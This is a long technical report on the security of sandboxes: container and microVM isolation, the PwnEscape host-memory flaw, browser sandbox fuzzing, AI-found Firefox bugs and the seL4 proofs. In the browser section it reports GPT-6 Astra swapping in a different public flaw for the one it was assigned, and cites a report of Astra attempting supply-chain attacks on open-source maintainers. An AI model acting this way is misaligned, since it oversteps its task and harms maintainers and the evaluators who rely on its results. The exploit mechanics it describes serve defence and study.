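The 14 features are parts of the kernel interface that attackers have used in past exploits, such as io_uring, BPF and user namespaces. The researchers counted a feature as reachable if a request from inside the sandbox got to the kernel code that handles it. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, because the code may contain no flaw that an attacker could use, the kernel may already have the fix, or other defenses may stop the attack.

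For microVMs, the count also doesn't separate the guest's kernel from the host's. Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that an exploit's success depends on the version of the guest's kernel, which implies that many of the probes reached that kernel, not the host's. An attacker who exploited a feature there would control only the guest, whereas in a container the same feature belongs to the host's kernel. One microVM product in the study, built on a monitor called Cloud Hypervisor, had 12 reachable features, one more than the container, but this doesn't mean the container isolates code better.

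One of those 12 leads to the host, though. The product lets ordinary programs in the guest use KVM to create nested virtual machines, and the Januscape flaw was in nested virtualization.

gVisor is clearly ahead on fuzzing. Google runs syzkaller against it continuously and publishes the results, and gVisor's developers also fuzz its system-call filters. None of the three microVM monitors in the study had a continuous public fuzzer. Firecracker's public code contains no fuzzer, but it has a build option that makes its behavior repeatable for anyone who wants to connect one. Amazon probably fuzzes Firecracker privately, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov acknowledge, but outsiders can't check how thoroughly.

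The researchers found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of gVisor's three published flaws. This is weak evidence about how well the fuzzing works, because gVisor's developers may fix many of the fuzzer's findings without publishing them as vulnerabilities. They released fixes for recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws received public identifiers.

### Memory errors in Rust monitors

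Both of Firecracker's flaws became public in 2026. One was in the jailer and let an attacker overwrite a file on the host through a link. The other, an out-of-bounds write in the code for PCI devices, let a guest corrupt the memory of the Firecracker process. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov finished their study in May, nobody had published a complete escape using either flaw.

An out-of-bounds write is possible in a Rust program because programmers can mark sections of code as unsafe, and the compiler doesn't fully check memory accesses there. A monitor needs some unsafe code to work with the guest's memory and the host's kernel.

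Cloud Hypervisor, also written in Rust, had a use-after-free in its virtual disk. According to the official advisory, an attacker could develop it into a full escape. The flaw was in how Cloud Hypervisor handled disk requests that the host's kernel completes in the background. Such requests are hard to handle safely in Rust because the compiler can't determine how long the kernel will keep using a piece of memory.

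Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzers, including one for the virtual disk, but their automated checks compiled the fuzzers without running them. A researcher from Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, found the flaw in a manual audit. Running the virtual disk fuzzer might have found it earlier, though nobody has shown this.

Fixes can also be slow to reach the products that use these monitors. Amazon released the fix for Firecracker's out-of-bounds write on April 7, 2026. More than six weeks later, the self-hosted version of E2B's product still used a Firecracker build from April 2025 by default. The build that E2B's cloud service uses isn't public.

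### What a separate kernel buys

Linux developers published about 3,500 kernel vulnerabilities in the two years the study covers, compared with 11 across all five isolation engines. A guest with its own kernel keeps most kernel flaws away from the host.

Copy Fail, the April 2026 flaw that let programs alter files in the kernel's page cache, shows the difference. All containers on a machine share one page cache, so an attacker in one container could alter a file used by another container or the host. Filters and restricted views don't necessarily prevent this. *Dirty Frag*, a sandbox vendor's post about a similar flaw, points out that the kernel enforces these protections, so an exploit against the kernel can bypass them.

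In a microVM, the same exploit changes only the guest's cache. It may give the attacker root access in the guest, but it doesn't give them control of the host. E2B says that its customers' guests weren't vulnerable to the exploit at all, because it builds their kernel without the affected encryption interface. E2B sells Firecracker sandboxes, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison with containers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov reach much the same conclusion about a flaw in the same kernel component, apparently Copy Fail itself. They find that the flaw threatens containers directly and microVMs only through the guest's kernel, and that gVisor is largely unaffected.

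E2B advises container operators to block the type of socket that leads to the code affected by Copy Fail, since almost no legitimate program uses that type. An operator who had done this before April would have been safe from the flaw, but few people can predict which obscure interface will turn out to be dangerous.

Likewise, the 948 root exploits from OpenAI's October run would normally give an attacker inside a microVM control of only the guest.

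### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

Vercel, a cloud company, sells sandboxes in which customers and their AI agents can run untrusted code. Each sandbox is a container inside its own Firecracker microVM. Vercel (2026) announced a public challenge to break out of these sandboxes, which ran from August 18 to September 1. The company offered up to $50,000 per report from a pool of $1 million, and paid only for attacks that researchers demonstrated on a live sandbox.

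Vercel's rules treated the microVM as the boundary. Participants could assume root access in the container and full control of the guest's kernel. Escaping from the container into the guest earned nothing. Participants could also attack the sandbox's firewall, which runs on the host so that a guest can't switch it off. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an open-weight AI model without safeguards to try to escape the sandbox. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine for testing and wrote a fuzzer.

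The challenge produced one finding that Vercel rated critical. Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai, a company that sells security testing, describes it in *PwnEscape*. Yibelo's team looked beyond the hypervisor because a guest also sends data to many other parts of the host. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the code analysis, while people chose the direction and checked its findings on real systems. The team found the underlying flaw within three days.

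Outsiders did not know at first where the flaw was. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, describing it on October 3 as a flaw in KVM. Technical details published on October 15 placed it in the Linux kernel's networking code.

### A checksum in the wrong place

Network packets carry checksums, numbers that let the receiver detect damage in transit. Linux often postpones computing a checksum because the network card may be able to do it. In the meantime, the kernel keeps a record with the packet of where the data to be checked begins and how far from that point to write the result. A virtual machine can influence both values for packets it sends, and so can influence where the host's kernel writes the two-byte checksum.

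The postponed checksum should be written in the part of the packet that belongs to TCP or UDP, the protocols carried inside the packet. Yibelo found that a guest could make the kernel write it inside the IPv4 header, which contains the packet's addresses and the header's own length. The host's kernel first checked the header and found it valid. It later computed the checksum, wrote it over part of the header, and kept using the header without checking it again. Because the header's length was now wrong, the kernel could treat memory outside the packet's buffer as part of the packet.

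OpenNET's *PwnEscape* (2026) classifies this as a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which data changes between being checked and being used. Exploiting it didn't require a second virtual processor to change the data at the right moment, because the kernel itself changed the header.

The two values are difficult to check when a packet arrives because other headers, such as Ethernet's, can come before the IPv4 header, and the kernel removes these as it processes the packet. A starting point that looks far enough into the original packet may actually be inside the IPv4 header.

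In December 2025, ten months before PwnEscape became public, the developer Junrui Luo proposed a patch for a related weakness in the same checksum function on the kernel's networking mailing list. Luo warned that removing headers could leave the function with a negative starting point and cause out-of-bounds accesses. A reviewer asked for a specific example. There is no evidence that Luo had found the same flaw or that the patch would have prevented PwnEscape, but the exchange again illustrates how hard it is to judge a suspected bug without a reproducer.

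### What worked in production and what worked in the lab

Yibelo demonstrated only the memory leak on Vercel's production systems, but a guest that can read any of the host's memory has already crossed the isolation boundary. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), each packet could leak about 32 bytes of host memory, and the guest could leak more by sending more packets. The bytes came from outside the packet's own buffer, so an attacker using only this leak would probably have little control over what they contained. Vercel said that none of the reports it received demonstrated access to customer data.

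Yibelo achieved the more serious results on pwn.ai's own machines, which were set up to match Vercel's. There, two packets could crash the host and every sandbox on it. The team also used the flaw to gain root access to a host. Yibelo stressed that the team was not claiming to have run commands as root on any company's production systems.

*Firecracker VM Escape*, published by Yibelo in November, describes a further attack on "a Firecracker setup". Code in the guest used the flaw to take control of the Firecracker process and run commands as root on the host, while Firecracker and the guest kept working normally. This is the strongest evidence that the flaw allows a full escape from Firecracker, but it comes from a company that sells security services and doesn't concern a named production service. Vercel's confirmation covers the leak.

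The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. An attacker first has to run code in a guest, which anyone can do by renting a virtual machine. The Hacker News found no reports of real attacks when the flaw became public.

### A deliberately partial fix

Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix, which adds the same check at five places in the kernel's networking code. Before the kernel completes a postponed checksum, it now checks that the checksum's starting point doesn't lie inside the IPv4 header.

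The kernel's description of the fix, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026), calls it "a defence in depth measure". It says that the kernel shouldn't accept such packets at all, and that a fuller check on incoming packets is coming but "needs more work". That check would protect all the code that handles a packet after it arrives, whereas the current fix protects only the five places where Tsirkin added it. The fuller check is probably taking longer partly because the kernel removes headers after a packet arrives.

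PwnEscape matters more if other code contains the same mistake. Yibelo claims that it belongs to a new class of attacks, in which checksum values from an untrusted source alter parts of a packet that the kernel has already checked. If so, similar flaws may exist elsewhere in the networking code. pwn.ai benefits from presenting its discovery as the first of many, but Tsirkin's plan for a broader check suggests that the kernel's developers also see a wider problem.

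As with Januscape, cloud companies had to install the fix on their hosts. The day after the disclosure, AlmaLinux offered corrected kernels for testing and asked users to help verify them before general release (*PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)*, 2026). Guyot (2026) reported in *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* that hosting companies had begun restarting servers by October 19.

### Host code beyond the hypervisor

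PwnEscape depended on an error in the host kernel's C code, not on a mistake in Firecracker, so Firecracker's use of Rust couldn't prevent it. The guest sent packets through its assigned network card, and Firecracker passed them on using system calls that its filter has to allow. The host's kernel then processed them with full privileges. The kernel also enforces the restrictions that the filter and the jailer place on the Firecracker process, so an attacker who can change the kernel's memory can get around them.

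Sending a packet takes only one of Firecracker's 55 allowed system calls, but that call leads into networking code much larger than Firecracker's own 85,000 lines. The number of allowed calls therefore doesn't measure this exposure, and it is hard to judge even from a list of them which code an attacker can run. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had warned that a small attack surface limits the code an attacker can run but not the number of bugs in it.

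The attack surface of a virtual machine therefore includes every part of the host that handles data from the guest, whether or not it belongs to the hypervisor. Yibelo's list includes device emulation, virtual networking, packet filters and memory allocators. Vercel's firewall belongs on it too, because it has to process the guest's traffic to block forbidden addresses, and that gives an attacker more host code to attack.

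Testing efforts often define the isolation boundary more narrowly. Hypervisor fuzzers mostly target emulated devices and the virtual processor, and may stop once a device has accepted a packet. Syzkaller tests Linux's networking code, but mainly with programs running on the same kernel, and those programs may not combine a guest's packets and checksum values in the way PwnEscape requires. Google's kvmCTF pays only for flaws in KVM, so PwnEscape would probably not have qualified, even though it could give an attacker the same control of the host as a KVM escape.

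Removing the network card would have closed this route, but most cloud customers need a network. Removing the floppy controller would have stopped VENOM, and hardly any customers needed a floppy drive.

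## Fuzzing browser sandboxes

Browser makers can remove very little of a browser's attack surface, because websites need to run scripts, play video, draw 3D graphics and store data. Hostile pages can therefore reach a great deal of code in Chrome and Firefox. The developers assume that attackers will sometimes take control of this code, so they confine most of it to renderer processes, which Firefox calls content processes.

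### From a web page to the operating system

Both browsers normally put different sites in different renderers, so an attacker who takes over one renderer doesn't find another site's data in its memory. On Linux, each renderer has a restricted view of the system and a filter on its system calls, much as Firecracker does. It generally can't open the user's files or connect to the network by itself.

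When a page needs something the sandbox blocks the renderer from doing itself, the renderer sends a message to a process with more rights. For example, when a user clicks a button to upload a photo, the renderer asks the browser's main process to show a file picker. The user chooses a photo, and the main process gives the renderer access to that one file. An attacker who controls the renderer can skip the picker and ask for a different file, such as a private key, so the main process must check the request against its own record of what the user chose.

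The renderer also sends drawing commands to a graphics process, which usually has a weaker sandbox because it needs access to the graphics driver.

The Black Hat conference slides *Let the Cache Cache* (2024) show the usual stages of an attack on Chrome. The attacker uses a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, to corrupt memory, uses that corruption to read and write memory freely, and then runs code in the renderer. To escape the renderer, the attacker needs another flaw, either in Chrome's sandbox or in the operating system's kernel.

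Some attacks do not need both steps. An attacker who only wants data from the site that the renderer is displaying may not need to escape the sandbox. If a privileged process reads data straight from the network, a flaw in that process can let an attacker skip compromising the renderer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists one such flaw, in which a malicious reply from a DNS server (which translates website names into addresses) could leak memory from Firefox's main process.

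### JavaScript engines and Fuzzilli

JavaScript engines are a common starting point because any page can give them a program to run. To make scripts faster, an engine's just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates the parts that run often into machine code while the page is open. The compiler makes assumptions based on how the script has behaved so far, for example that an array that has only held numbers will continue to do so, and leaves out checks that seem unnecessary. If a script can break such an assumption without the engine detecting it, the machine code may treat a number as a pointer. This error, called type confusion, often lets an attacker corrupt memory in a controlled way.

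A fuzzer that changes random characters in a script mostly produces syntax errors. Samuel Groß's fuzzer, Fuzzilli, instead mutates programs in its own intermediate language, FuzzIL, and translates them into JavaScript only to run them. A slightly simplified program looks like this:

```
v0 <- LoadInteger 5
v1 <- CreateArray [v0, v0]
v2 <- GetElement v1, 0
v3 <- BinaryOperation v2, '+', v0
```

It creates the array `[5, 5]` and adds 5 to the first element. Because every line names its inputs, Fuzzilli can swap one input for another, change the plus sign to a minus or insert lines from a different program, and the result is still valid JavaScript. Fuzzilli also generates functions and calls them many times so that the engine compiles them. Otherwise it uses the usual coverage-guided loop. Groß and colleagues published a six-month evaluation in 2023, in which Fuzzilli found 17 confirmed security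 vulnerabilities.

Coverage is a weaker guide in a compiler than in an image parser. The same compiler code runs whether it correctly or wrongly decides that a check is unnecessary, so coverage may not distinguish a program that comes close to triggering a bug from any other. A wrong decision may also produce only a wrong number, which no sanitizer reports. To catch such errors, testers can run a script with and without the JIT compiler and compare the results.

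Fuzzing can miss bugs even in extensively tested code, as happened with one of Mozilla's 2026 bugs. Mozilla staff and outside researchers had fuzzed the affected code in Firefox's compiler, but a faulty comparison could still make the compiler skip filling in a new WebAssembly object (WebAssembly is a compact format for programs on web pages). The script could then use whatever the memory contained before.

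### Fuzzing messages between processes

Chrome's processes communicate through a system called Mojo. For each interface, developers write a file that lists its messages and the types of data they contain. Chrome needs these files anyway to generate the code that sends and receives messages, so a fuzzer can use them as descriptions of the interfaces with little extra work, whereas syzkaller's developers have to write most of their descriptions by hand.

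MojoLPM, a tool in Chrome's source code, turns these files into fuzzers. A test is a list of actions, such as connecting to an interface or sending it a message. A reply can contain a connection to another interface, which later actions can use, much as a syzkaller program uses a file it opened earlier. The fuzzer acts as a compromised renderer and sends its messages to the main process's real code.

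Developers still have to write the setup for each fuzzer, and MojoLPM can't test parts of the browser that this setup leaves out. The interface files also describe only the form of a message. They may specify that a request contains a file's path, but not that the user must have chosen that file, so the fuzzer wouldn't detect it if the main process wrongly granted the request.

Christian Holler described in 2024 how Mozilla fuzzes Firefox with Nyx, a snapshot system that researchers also use on hypervisors. Mozilla's engineers run a complete copy of Firefox in a virtual machine, take a snapshot when a message reaches the main process, and try many altered versions of the message from that point. This tests the main process in a realistic state without a hand-built test environment, but the tests can start only from states that the browser reached before the snapshot.

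Mozilla calls sandbox escapes "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing" and says its newer techniques have had only some success. Many escapes depend on the timing of several processes or on a particular sequence of earlier events.

### Continuous fuzzing on ClusterFuzz

Google runs many of Chrome's fuzzers on ClusterFuzz, which does roughly for Chrome what syzbot does for Linux, from fuzzing new builds around the clock to confirming the fixes.

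When Google released ClusterFuzz's source code in February 2019, it said the service had found more than 16,000 bugs in Chrome. As of February 2023, the project's page listed about 27,000 bugs found in Google's software, including Chrome. The second total covers more programs, so subtracting the first from it doesn't give the number of Chrome bugs found in those four years. Both totals also include ordinary crashes, and most browser bugs are outside the code that a compromised renderer would attack to escape the sandbox.

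As with syzbot, more machines don't help with an interface that nobody has written a fuzzer for.

### V8's heap sandbox

Google has also built a boundary inside the renderer, called the V8 sandbox or heap sandbox. According to V8's developers, every Chrome exploit that Google caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 started with memory corruption in a renderer, and 60% of the flaws were in V8. Rewriting V8 in Rust would not solve this problem, because the invalid memory access often happens in machine code that V8's compiler generates and the Rust compiler never checks.

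V8's heap sandbox keeps JavaScript objects in a reserved region of the renderer's address space. Objects in the region refer to each other by their distance from its start, so if an attacker overwrites one of these references, it still points inside the region. To refer to something outside, an object stores a number that V8 looks up in a protected table. An attacker who changes the number can only pick a different entry, and V8 checks that the entry has the right type.

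The design assumes that the attacker has already exploited a V8 flaw and can read and change everything in the region at any time. The rest of V8 therefore can't trust any length or table index it reads there, just as QEMU can't trust what it reads from a guest's memory.

A fuzzer would normally have to exploit V8 before it could test this boundary, which is too difficult to do by random mutation. Test builds therefore give scripts functions for directly reading and overwriting memory in the region. The fuzzer corrupts some objects and lets V8 continue. Crashes are common and mostly harmless, so the test reports only signs that V8 improperly accessed memory outside the region.

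Researchers can use the same functions to look for flaws, and Google's bounty program has accepted reports of heap-sandbox bypasses since 2024. A separate program, v8CTF, pays for complete V8 exploits. It gives $10,000 to the first person to exploit a given flaw in the version of V8 that Chrome currently uses, even if the flaw is already public (Lee and Brumley, *ExploitBench*, 2026).

The Black Hat slides describe an escape from the heap sandbox through its WebAssembly code, using a technique the presenters called field confusion.

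Lee and Brumley measured how well AI models can exploit known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. They gave each model 41 flaws, one at a time, with a short description and the patch that fixed it. The model had up to 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the results, the heap sandbox and V8's other standard defenses were on. Lee and Brumley recorded how far each attempt got. For example, they counted an exploit as able to read memory outside the heap sandbox only if it returned a random number that the test had hidden there.

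The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw and often caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 escaped the heap sandbox, using a single WebAssembly flaw. Flaws in the JIT compiler were especially hard for these models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, including some in the JIT compiler.

The tests ran V8 in a small standalone program, without Chrome's process sandbox. In Chrome, the same result would give an attacker control of the renderer but not a way to escape the process sandbox.

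Within months, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the benchmark, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The score combines five attempts at each flaw, and the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a case where Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different public one from memory instead.

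OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. The heap sandbox evidently doesn't reliably stop a model this strong, at least when the model starts with a known flaw and its patch.

### Escapes in attacks and contests

Much less is known about how often attackers escape the process sandbox. Google fixed eight Chrome flaws in 2025 that attackers were already using. Four were in V8, two in graphics code, one in Mojo and one in the code that loads pages. An attacker who uses a V8 flaw to take over a user's computer also needs a way out of the renderer, so there were probably more escapes than this list shows. Some may have relied on operating system flaws, which are listed elsewhere, and others may have gone unnoticed.

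Kaspersky, a security company, found the Mojo flaw in March 2025 while investigating attacks on Russian organizations. Victims only had to click a link in an email. A handle gives a Windows program access to something such as a file or another process. Because of a logical error, Chrome's main process could give the renderer a handle that the renderer should never have had. Kaspersky didn't obtain the flaw that the attackers first used to take over the renderer. After Google fixed the Mojo flaw, Mozilla's developers checked Firefox's message code and found a similar error.

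Later that year, Google paid a researcher known as Micky $250,000 for another escape through Mojo that also involved handles. The reward equals Google's top prize for escaping a KVM virtual machine. In errors like these, the browser gives a valid handle to the wrong process. This involves no invalid memory access, so a fuzzer that relies on AddressSanitizer would probably miss them.

Pwn2Own, a contest where researchers attack fully updated products for cash, shows a similar difference between taking over a renderer and escaping it. In Vancouver in 2024, Manfred Paul broke into Chrome, Edge, Safari and Firefox, but only the Firefox attack included a sandbox escape, which earned $100,000. The Black Hat presenters also won a prize there for an attack on Chrome and Edge that stayed inside the renderer. In Berlin in 2025, two entries earned $50,000 each for taking over Firefox's content process,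 but neither escaped it.

Someone may have had a working Firefox escape in 2025 without using it in the contest. Contestants choose what to attack, and someone with an escape may prefer to sell it or report it elsewhere.

The other way out of a renderer is through a kernel flaw, which can be much cheaper. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that Hyunwoo Kim earned $5,000 for combining two flaws to gain higher privileges on Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Kim won in the fourth round, however, and the first winner against a target usually earns more. An attacker also can't use a kernel flaw to escape a renderer if the sandbox's filter blocks the system calls needed to reach it.

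### The Firefox 147 experiment

In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search Firefox for new flaws, starting with the JavaScript engine. The model reported its first use-after-free within twenty minutes. Over two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in 2025. Anthropic had the model scan nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports.

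Anthropic then tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the bugs it had found. To succeed, an exploit had to read and write a file on the test machine. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the test with Mythos Preview, using the flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had fixed in version 148. The model produced a working exploit 181 times. In another 29 attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of a complete exploit. These figures count successful attempts, not distinct flaws in the engine.

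In both tests, the exploits ran in a test program that imitated a Firefox content process, without the process sandbox or some of the browser's other defenses. The sandbox should stop actions such as reading and writing local files. The jump from 2 to 181 therefore shows that AI had become much better at taking over a content process, but gives no evidence about its ability to escape one.

Carlini and colleagues also report separate attacks that did break out of the sandbox. In one, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the renderer and the operating system's sandbox. In another, people helped the model extend an exploit until a web page could write to the visitor's kernel. The flaws had no fixes yet, so Anthropic withheld the browsers' names and published only digital fingerprints of the exploits. The fingerprints would let Anthropic prove later that it had the exploits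 at the time, but outsiders couldn't use them to check what the exploits did.

### A complete escape by GPT-6 Astra

By September, OpenAI had a similar result with less human help. It gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a browser it has not named. OpenAI reports that Astra found new flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file.

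Gooding, citing OpenAI's technical report on the model, writes that Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas. The first complete attack took 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the test version of the browser lacked some of the official release's defenses, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack.

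In tests by the security lab Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its successful attacks were on browsers, but it didn't succeed against any fully hardened target. This suggests that a complete escape was still hard for Astra to repeat reliably, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because Irregular used different targets and rules.

The attack on the official release and Anthropic's earlier results together show that strong models can defeat the process sandbox and the defenses inside the renderer. It is harder to estimate how often such a model would succeed against a current browser, because OpenAI's result is a single successful attack and neither company has given a success rate for complete escapes.

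### Firefox's 423 fixes in April 2026

Developers have used the same models to look for flaws before attackers do. In 2025, Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox. The number rose to 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April.

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
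| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

Fuzzing therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the fixes. But the 37 or so bugs found by fuzzing and other internal methods were still more than Mozilla fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025, so AI didn't replace the older methods.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as highly severe, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access that a normal visit to a web page could trigger, Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort, and doesn't usually build an exploit to check. This avoids underrating dangerous bugs because their first report looks harmless, a problem SyzScope found in Linux. But the 180 probably include some bugs that nobody could exploit.

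Mozilla built its AI bug-finding system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure. A model looks for a bug in a particular file, writes a test case and runs it, so Mozilla can discard suspected bugs that the model fails to reproduce. In the search for sandbox escapes, Mozilla lets the model change Firefox's source code as long as the changed code runs only in the content process, because an attacker who had taken over that process could run any code there.

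Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports. In four of them, a compromised content process attacks the main process, and these four show why fuzzers have trouble with the boundary between the two processes.

One bug involves how Firefox stores JavaScript values. Ordinary numbers and object pointers share a 64-bit format, and the engine marks pointers with bit patterns that normal calculations never produce. A content process could send such a pattern labeled as a number, and the main process would accept it and later treat it as a pointer. To find this bug, a fuzzer would have to choose one of these patterns and send it in a message whose contents the main process would later treat as a pointer.

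Two others were race conditions. In one, the main process was vulnerable for long enough only if the content process sent it thousands of certificate hashes. Coverage feedback does little to guide a fuzzer towards a list that long, as with the long name in the NFS bug.

The fourth was a design mistake. A content process could send the main process an image to use as wallpaper, and the main process would decode it. Image decoders are complicated and have often had memory errors, so a flaw in one could have given an attacker control of the main process. A fuzzer would report nothing unless it found such a flaw. Recognizing the design mistake requires knowing that the image comes from an untrusted process and that the main process shouldn't decode it.

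Another report describes a gap in RLBox, Firefox's counterpart to the heap sandbox. RLBox confines some third-party libraries to their own part of a process's memory, and Firefox has to check any value it takes from them. In this case, the check was incomplete. As with the heap sandbox, the boundary holds only if the code that receives data from the confined side is correct.

The models also found old bugs outside the sandbox code. A table with more than 65,535 rows could overflow a 16-bit field, and fuzzers had missed this for years even though the test case is very small. Another bug had been in Firefox for 20 years, in the code that transforms XML documents.

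In its announcement of the fixes, quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, Mozilla said that the best human researchers rely mainly on reasoning about source code to find bugs that fuzzers can't, and that Mythos Preview could now do this just as well. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort to fix the bugs.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that the model had helped find another 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Some may be in code that Mozilla added after April, and the total doesn't show how many could help an attacker escape the content process.

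In the years before the AI search, several researchers escaped the sandbox by altering prototypes in Firefox's main process. Prototypes are shared templates that JavaScript objects take their behavior from. Mozilla responded by making these prototypes unchangeable by default, rather than fixing each case separately. When its engineers read the logs of the AI search, they found many attempts to escape in this way, all of which the change had blocked.

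## The formally verified seL4 kernel and the hardware beneath it

Mozilla closed off one family of escapes in advance by making prototypes unchangeable. A formal proof goes further, ruling out every violation of a stated rule for all possible inputs. The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a small kernel that researchers in Australia finished verifying in 2009. Its developers say the proved code has had no defects since, which makes seL4 the strongest counterexample to the idea that every isolation boundary leaks.

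seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves as much work as possible to ordinary processes. As Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4*, it manages threads, memory mappings, processor time, interrupts and calls between processes. Drivers, file systems and network code all run in user mode. The kernel therefore needs only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, about a thousandth as many as a conventional one.

Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, which are tokens kept by the kernel. Each capability identifies one object, such as a page of memory, and the operations its holder may perform on it. A program without a capability for an object can't access it.

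### How the proof works

The proof starts from an abstract specification, which describes mathematically what each kernel operation does but not how the code does it. As a simplified example, suppose the specification describes a set of waiting threads, and deleting a thread removes it from the set. The C code might store this set as a linked list. The proof defines when a list in memory matches a set, then shows that if they match before a deletion, they also match afterwards. If the code freed a thread's record but left a pointer to it in the list, this step would fail.

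The seL4 proof shows that the code and its specification start in matching states and that every kernel operation preserves the match. The code therefore does only what the specification allows, whatever sequence of system calls it receives. This property is called refinement.

A fuzzer tests particular values, while a proof has to cover every possible value. Trying to verify Linux's NFS server would have exposed the 23-year-old overflow in it, because the proof would have required showing that every permitted name fits in the buffer.

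People wrote the seL4 proof by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step. In Isabelle, the word "sorry" marks a statement that still lacks a proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry" on July 29, 2009.

A compiler bug could still produce a faulty kernel from correct C code. For some processors, a second set of tools therefore proves that the compiled kernel has the behavior assumed in the C proof, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base.

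### From correct code to isolation

A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specification permits something harmful. The researchers therefore also proved that the specification enforces integrity, meaning that a program can't change data without authorization, and confidentiality, meaning that it can't learn information without authorization.

Integrity carries over directly from the specification to the code. If the specification never allows a forbidden write, code that follows it never makes one. Confidentiality is harder, because a specification may leave some choices open. If it requires only that a call return some number, code that returns another user's password as a number still obeys it. The researchers had to remove such freedom from the specification before they could prove confidentiality.

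### The cost of the proof

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code.

The project took about 25 person-years. In slides, Heiser (2009) attributes 12 of these to verifying the kernel and 10 to building general tools for the proof. The first C version took two weeks to write. Testing found 16 bugs, and verification then found 160 more in the C code and about 150 each in the design and the specification. Debugging and testing lasted only two months, though, so these figures don't show how the proof would compare with a decade of fuzzing.

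Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification 1,000 times as long as seL4's would take a million times as much work. If developers could split it into 1,000 equal and independent parts, it would take only 1,000 times as much, or 11,000 person-years based on the 11 that Heiser now gives for seL4's first correctness proof. The parts of a real kernel depend on one another, so the actual effort would fall between these two estimates.

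### Which versions have a proof

Each proof applies to a specific processor and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later milestones from Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs.

| Configuration | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualization | yes | no | no |
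| 64-bit Arm with virtualization | yes | yes | yes, since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality version | yes, since June 2026 | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 without virtualization | yes | no | no |
| Several cores, any processor | no | no | no |

The mixed-criticality version of seL4 limits how much processor time each task can use, so less important tasks can't delay critical ones. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a multicore design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

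A typical cloud server has many x86 cores and uses virtualization, so no current seL4 proof covers it. Neutrality, a member of the seL4 Foundation, is building Atoll, a cloud platform that extends the proofs to such uses. June Andronick, Proofcraft's chief executive, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel.

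### What the proofs assume

Even a fully verified configuration depends on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The main ones are:

- The processor and memory work as the formal model predicts.
- The handwritten assembly is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines, which enter and leave the kernel and control the hardware directly, including its caches.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into the right starting state.
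- Devices that access memory by themselves don't overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality only, information can't leak through hardware in ways that the model leaves out. The Foundation says this is known to be false, because the proof doesn't cover timing.

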